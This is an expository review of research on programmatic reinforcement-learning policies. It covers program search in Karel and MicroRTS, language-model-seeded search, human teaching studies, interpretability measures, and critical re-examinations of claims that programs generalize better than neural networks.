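| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | CEBS | Hill climbing over programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The clearest case is DoorKey, where the robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a door, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal behind it. All three vector searches got stuck after earning the first 0.5.

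Carvalho and colleagues first checked whether neighbouring programs behave more alike in the learned space than in the ordinary one, as its designers intended. They made up to ten successive changes to each of 1,000 random programs and measured how much of the original action sequence remained unchanged. The two spaces gave similar results, even though the ordinary one needs no training.

They then ran hill climbing from 10,000 random starting points in each space. On every task, the search over programs was at least as likely as the search in the learned space to reach a given return, and often much more likely. The learned space had more local maxima, points where no small change improves the program's return. It did contain better programs for DoorKey that the search couldn't reach from a random start. When they started from the vector of a good program, they found one with a return of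 0.72.

The simpler method outperformed the two learned spaces on their own tasks, which is strong evidence against those two but weaker evidence against learned spaces in general. Carvalho and colleagues think a learned space could help if it left fewer programs to examine or guided the search better, and they regard building one as an open problem.

### Searching by behaviour

A search directly over programs can waste much of its time testing programs that are written differently but behave the same. Karel's grammar, for example, allows "repeat 0 times: move", which does nothing. In *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, Moraes and Lelis (2024) measured this redundancy in MicroRTS by making 1,000 variants of each of 50 random programs. On average, 19% of the variants behaved exactly like the original.

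Their solution is a library of program pieces that behave differently from one another. They run an ordinary search on one map and collect the pieces of all the programs it tries. They then run each piece on 400 game situations and record its actions. If two pieces' actions match in all 400, only one goes into the library.

On a new map, the search usually takes replacement parts from the library, but one time in five it grows a random part from the grammar, in case the library lacks something needed. With library parts alone, the share of variants that behaved like the original fell to 1%. LEAPS also organised its search by behaviour, but it was designed to make neighbours behave similarly, whereas Moraes and Lelis try to ensure that neighbours don't behave identically.

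With the same number of games, the new method found stronger programs than ordinary local search on five of six maps. The methods tied on the sixth, where a very simple strategy was good enough. The new method also did better than a search that started from the best program for the first map, so the variety in the library helped more than one good starting point.

The synthesized programs had average winning rates of 63% against COAC, 74% against Mayari and 83% against RAISocketAI, a neural player. These were the winners of the last three MicroRTS competitions, but their creators had prepared them for only two of the six maps. On the smaller of those two maps, the programs' winning rate against RAISocketAI was only 41%. This is because their language has no commands for controlling individual units closely in combat, so more searching would not produce programs that can do it.

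### Language models as a source of programs

A library has to be built from earlier searches, whereas a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of code. In *Language Models Speed Up Local Search for Finding Programmatic Policies*, Sadmine, Baier and Lelis (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write a starting program, then improved it with hill climbing. They gave the model the grammar, an explanation of the functions and the program to beat. The model had five attempts at each opponent, and from the second onwards they also gave it some information about how its previous attempt had played.

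In a version of the park game with 60 gates, the programs could defend every gate after fewer than 20 games. Search alone made slow progress because the language had no loops, so a winning program had to list all the gates. When the poachers attacked only gate 1, search was likely to find the shortest answer, a program that defended only that gate. Programs from GPT-3.5 often defended gates 1, 2 and 3, which was more than that opponent required but a step towards the full solution.

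In MicroRTS, the model's own programs were good enough only against weak early opponents, but they gave the search better starting points, perhaps because they used different kinds of units. On the largest map, local search without the model needed about ten times as many games to reach a win rate of around 60%.

Sadmine and colleagues also tested why the language model helped. They replaced the function names with meaningless ones, so that `hasNumberOfUnits` became `b1`, but kept the explanations of what each function does. The system then did worse than local search without a language model. When they restored the names but left out the information about earlier attempts, it did about as well as the methods without a model. Both tests used only one small map, but they suggest that the model's advantage depended heavily on familiar names and on feedback about how its earlier programs played.

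Sadmine and colleagues call a language model only at the start of the search, whereas many other methods call one at every step, which can be expensive. *InnateCoder* (2025) combines this early use of the model with the idea of a library. It prompts a model many times for a MicroRTS strategy and uses the resulting programs as a source of options, which are reusable pieces of behaviour that a search can build into larger programs. Language models have become far better at programming since GPT-3.5, so a current model might need much less help from search than Sadmine and colleagues found.

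## The case for programs over neural networks, and its tests

Lelis's case for programs starts from the complaint that neural networks are hard to interpret. Brown (2021), in *Newly named AI chairs will help advance game-changing research*, quotes him on AlphaGo, the Go system that learned partly by playing against itself. Lelis said people might learn a little by watching it play, but it is very difficult to open it up and see what it has learned about the game.

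He made a similar point in the description, reproduced on Escavador, of a project he began in Brazil in 2019. His example was AlphaGo's 37th move in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake because professionals didn't play that way, but it turned out to be brilliant, and AlphaGo produced no explanation for it. The project is called *Inteligência Artificial Consciente*, or "Conscious Artificial Intelligence". Lelis uses "conscious" to describe algorithms that take people into account, not machine consciousness. He wanted the algorithms to teach people what they had worked out, put exercises in a helpful order, judge how hard a task is for a human learner, communicate through their actions, and solve planning problems with people.

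Lelis proposes programs as a remedy. If the programming language is suitable, people can read the program and might learn from it. In his Underline biography, he imagines compiling such programs into manuals that teach new ways of solving problems. Researchers in the field also often claim that programs generalize better out of distribution, meaning that they do better on problems that differ systematically from those used in training. In *Programmatic policies*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Lelis says only that programs may be easier to interpret and may generalize better, depending on the language. These claims need separate tests because a program can be easy to read but play badly, or generalize well but be too long to read.

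Lelis does not seem to have made any public statement on AI safety, risk or regulation.

### Teaching people what an algorithm has worked out

In curling, players slide rocks towards a target and score for those closest to the centre. In *Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions* (2021), Silva, Bowling and Lelis tried to teach beginners a strategy found by KR-UCT, a search algorithm that plays both sides and allows for shots that go slightly wrong. They chose an early position where KR-UCT had the red player stop a rock in the centre of the target, behind another red rock. They estimated that this gave red a 64% chance of winning.

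Their system justifies a shot by showing what would make it worse. It samples 10,000 slightly different shots and describes each result with yes-or-no features from curling manuals, such as whether the rock touches the centre line. It then finds the feature that best separates good shots from bad ones, and shows a shot that differs from the intended one in that feature but is otherwise as similar as possible. A caption gives the effect on the chance of winning. The system repeats this for the next most important feature.

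The researchers randomly divided 122 volunteers, most with little or no experience of curling, into three groups. All saw KR-UCT's shot. One group also saw the system's justifications, another saw justifications based on the least informative features, and the third saw none. Each volunteer then compared two possible shots in each of four new positions. The group with the system's justifications scored 2.83 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.61 for the group with poor justifications and 1.68 for the group with none.

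Choosing between the two shots at random would have given an average of 2. The other groups probably did worse than that because the researchers had picked positions in which beginners are drawn to the wrong shot, which stops closer to the centre. Volunteers could also explain their choices in writing. In the group with good justifications, 73% of the explanations mentioned protecting one rock with another, compared with 25% and 38% in the other groups.

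This is good evidence that people learned one idea and could use it in new positions. But all four test positions rewarded the same idea, and the test came straight after the lesson. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for experienced curlers or for strategies that involve several features at once.

The project's aim of ordering exercises led to a larger study in 2022, *Learning Curricula for Humans*, by Lelis, Nova and colleagues. They used puzzles from *The Witness* in which the player draws a line that separates black squares from white ones. They trained a policy on 2,369 puzzles with Bootstrap and Levin tree search, and treated the puzzles it solved earliest as the easiest. They let the search expand only one node per puzzle at first, and doubled the limit only when it stopped solving new puzzles. This gave a fine-grained ranking, which they averaged over 100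 runs. Their ranking of the nine puzzles that introduce the rule in the game matched the designer's order exactly.

They then recruited 685 people online who had never played the game. Each person received one of five sequences of nine puzzles, followed by three test puzzles, and had to work out the rule without help. One sequence came entirely from the system, which had picked nine puzzles at equal intervals from its ranking.

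| Sequence | Left before the test | Attempts per test puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| The game's own puzzles, in order | 39% | 3.95 |
| The system's selection | 48% | 2.26 |
| The game's puzzles, shuffled | 50% | 3.76 |
| The game's puzzles, reversed | 63% | 4.13 |
| Nine random puzzles | 63% | 3.30 |

People who reached the test solved about two of the three puzzles whichever sequence they had followed, but those given the system's selection needed far fewer attempts. Weaker solvers giving up before the test could explain some of this difference, but Lelis and colleagues think it is unlikely to explain all of it, because only slightly more people quit during the system's selection than during the game's own sequence. The last puzzle in the system's selection probably helped too, because its solution has to separate squares of the same colour, a rare trick that the first test puzzle also required.

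Neither study tested synthesized programs. The volunteers looked at pictures of curling shots or solved puzzles in a particular order, and the knowledge came from search algorithms. The results support the claim that people can learn from an algorithm's output, but suggest that they don't need a readable program to do so.

### Measuring whether a policy is readable

People can read a program's steps without seeing what the whole program does. The Karel program for the Seeder task has only six lines, and anyone can follow the robot from one square to the next. It is much harder to see from those lines that the robot will eventually put a marker on every square.

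Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition or measure of interpretability, so any claim about it depends on the definition chosen. They focus on whether a person could work out a policy's actions by hand. This can mean the effort of finding one action or of reading the whole policy. With a large decision tree, a person follows only one branch to find an action but has to read thousands of branches to know the whole policy.

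They used computing time as a stand-in for the effort of working out a policy's action, and file size for the effort of reading the whole policy. To make the comparison fair, they rewrote every policy as simple Python code that performs one operation after another. They applied this method to about 40,000 policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and small neural networks, that imitate larger neural networks. The measures led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but no type of policy had the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task. A compact neural network can be easier to read in full than a very deep decision tree.

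These measures don't suit the programs that Lelis's group writes. A person can understand "repeat 19 times: move" at a glance, but writing out every operation turns it into 19 separate moves. The measures also ignore whether a reader understands why a policy works. One policy that Kohler and colleagues print drives a car up a hill by calculating three sums, such as 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and taking the action with the highest sum. Anyone with a calculator can find the next action without understanding why the policy works.

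In his MIT talk, Lelis introduced his LINT score, which uses a large language model to assess how interpretable a program is. This should be cheaper than a user study, though Kohler and colleagues consider language models too inefficient for large experiments. A language model may also understand code that would baffle a person, so a high score can't replace a test with human readers.

### Racing on unfamiliar tracks

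Generalization is easier to measure than readability. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four papers in which programs had generalized better than neural networks. The team included Lelis and Zilles, one of his doctoral supervisors. Most of their experiments weaken the evidence for programs, although the title sounds like a defence of them. They argue that the networks did badly because of how the earlier researchers had trained them, and that the field needs tasks on which programs have a real advantage.

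Two of the papers, by Verma and colleagues, used the racing simulator TORCS. Their 2018 method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), imitates a neural policy. It generates many candidate programs and adjusts their constants to match the network's driving. A local search then starts from the candidate with the highest return and looks for programs that drive well and match the network's actions.

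The programs switch between PID controllers, standard formulas that correct an error according to its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. One program aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is very close to the middle of the track. The neural networks drove faster on the tracks they had trained on but crashed on new tracks that the programs completed.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped with sharper turns simply because they drove more slowly. To test this, they changed the reward for the neural network, which was

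$$\beta V\cos\theta-|V\sin\theta|-V|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line. For a car driving parallel to the track, this simplifies to $V(\beta-|d|)$. With the original $\beta$ of 1, driving faster increases the reward as long as the car is less than 1 unit from the centre. With the cautious value of 0.5, it does so only within half a unit.

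The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The brackets show how many of the cautious networks that had learned the training track also finished the new one.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
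| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

A neural network can therefore generalize on these tracks, but the percentages are based on few networks. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. Leaving out the others is reasonable because a developer would notice during training that they had failed. But a developer could not tell from the training track alone which of the 13 would crash on a new track.

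Speed also doesn't fully explain the results on the first three tracks. The program was only seven seconds slower than the original network on G-Track-1 and finished both new tracks, while the cautious networks were 16 seconds slower than the program and some of them failed. The second set of tracks fits this explanation better, because the cautious networks generalized while driving faster than the program. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that programs would stop generalizing if a better search made them faster on the training track, but they did not test this.

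### Larger grids and tighter parking spaces

The third paper introduced LEAPS, which finds Karel programs by searching through vectors. Training used grids of 8×8 or 12×12 squares, and testing used 100×100 grids. The paper's neural networks either took the whole grid as input or used an LSTM, a type of network with a memory, to process the robot's nearby surroundings.

Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network only the robot's nearby surroundings and its last action. Without the last action, it couldn't always tell what to do, because a staircase can look the same to the robot on the way up and on the way down. The average returns on the large grids were:

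| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | LSTM | Simple network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

This is the strongest of the four experiments. In a maze, a robot that senses only nearby squares can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. A network that receives the whole grid as input can learn to rely on many more details, most of which change when the grid grows. The programs already had the same restriction, because the designers of the Karel language chose what the robot could sense. Their generalization is therefore partly due to the choice of sensors.

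The experiment doesn't show that the simple network would beat better programs, because it didn't include hill climbing over programs, which Carvalho and colleagues found to be stronger than LEAPS. Harvester, where the robot has to collect markers from all over the grid, also remains unsolved. The simple network scored only 0.59 on the small grid, so it had not fully learned the task. A perfect score on the large grid was probably impossible, because the limit was 10,000 steps, and picking up a marker on each of nearly 10,000 squares and moving to the next takes almost twice that.

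The fourth paper, by Inala and colleagues, was about driving a car out of a parking space between two others. Its programs are state machines, which repeat one action until some condition makes them switch to another. For example, the car might drive forwards to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front, then backwards to the right, and repeat this until it can get out. During training, a teacher algorithm searches for successful sequences of actions that a state machine could imitate, and the state machine learns from them.

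Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural networks with gaps of 12.0 to 13.5 between the parked cars, then tested them with narrower gaps of 11.0 to 12.0. The state machines' success rate fell from 26% to 16%, and the networks' from 86% to 18%. The programs' success rate fell less, but it started much lower, and the networks still did slightly better on the harder problems.

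Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test problems, and none of the 15 networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues take this as a sign that programs generalize somewhat more reliably here. The evidence is weak, because even if each network had the same one-in-fifteen chance of solving every problem, there would be a 36% chance that none of them would.

### A maze that needs a memory

Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed SparseMaze, a task that should favour programs. It has wider corridors than the usual Karel maze, so following a wall may not lead to the goal. They argue that the agent has to remember where it has been, for instance in a queue, a list that returns its oldest item first. Neural networks struggle to learn such data structures.

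They trained a GRU, another network with a memory, on 20×20 mazes. For the program they used FunSearch, which repeatedly asks a language model for new versions of a program and builds on the best ones. After 21 rounds, the model, Qwen 2.5-Coder, had written breadth-first search, which checks all squares one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program scored 1.00 on both the original mazes and 100×100 ones, while the GRU scored 0.09 and 0.11.

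The program had far more information than the network. According to the paper's appendix, the language model's prompt explained how to look up every wall, the robot's position and the goal's position. The network apparently received only the robot's nearby surroundings and its last action. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can "jump around" the maze. Their program can do this because it plans the whole route on the map before the robot moves, whereas a robot without a map would have to walk back and forth between distant squares. In the Karel experiment, the same researchers had insisted that a network should see no more than the program does, a condition this comparison did not meet.

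The low score on large mazes isn't evidence of poor generalization either, because the network had never learned to solve the small ones. The program it was compared with came from a single run of FunSearch. Breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm, and the prompt described the task as a maze, so the language model probably adapted code that appeared many times in its training data. That is a sensible way to get a working program, but it doesn't show that the group's usual search methods could discover one. The Karel language from their earlier work couldn't express this program, because it has no variables to store a queue. A fair test would give the map to both agents or to neither.

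### From programs against networks to what a search can find

The same four researchers presented a later version, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In the abstract, they now argue that generalization requires a language or network that can express a policy that generalizes, and a search or training method that can find it. They no longer argue there that benchmarks undervalue programs, and they don't mention the maze, though it is still on the project's website.

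This explains the Karel results well. An LSTM can in principle express any rule that the simple network learned, but training didn't find it. Parking may be similar. The 2025 paper suggests that even a decision tree could solve the task if given the last action, yet the team could not train a network that generalized reliably.

The researchers conclude that programs and networks generalized about equally well in the earlier papers because the programming languages could express much the same policies as the networks. This is plausible for racing, where the programs are weighted sums and if-then-else statements. We can learn less from it about a language such as Python, in which a few lines can keep track of any number of squares.
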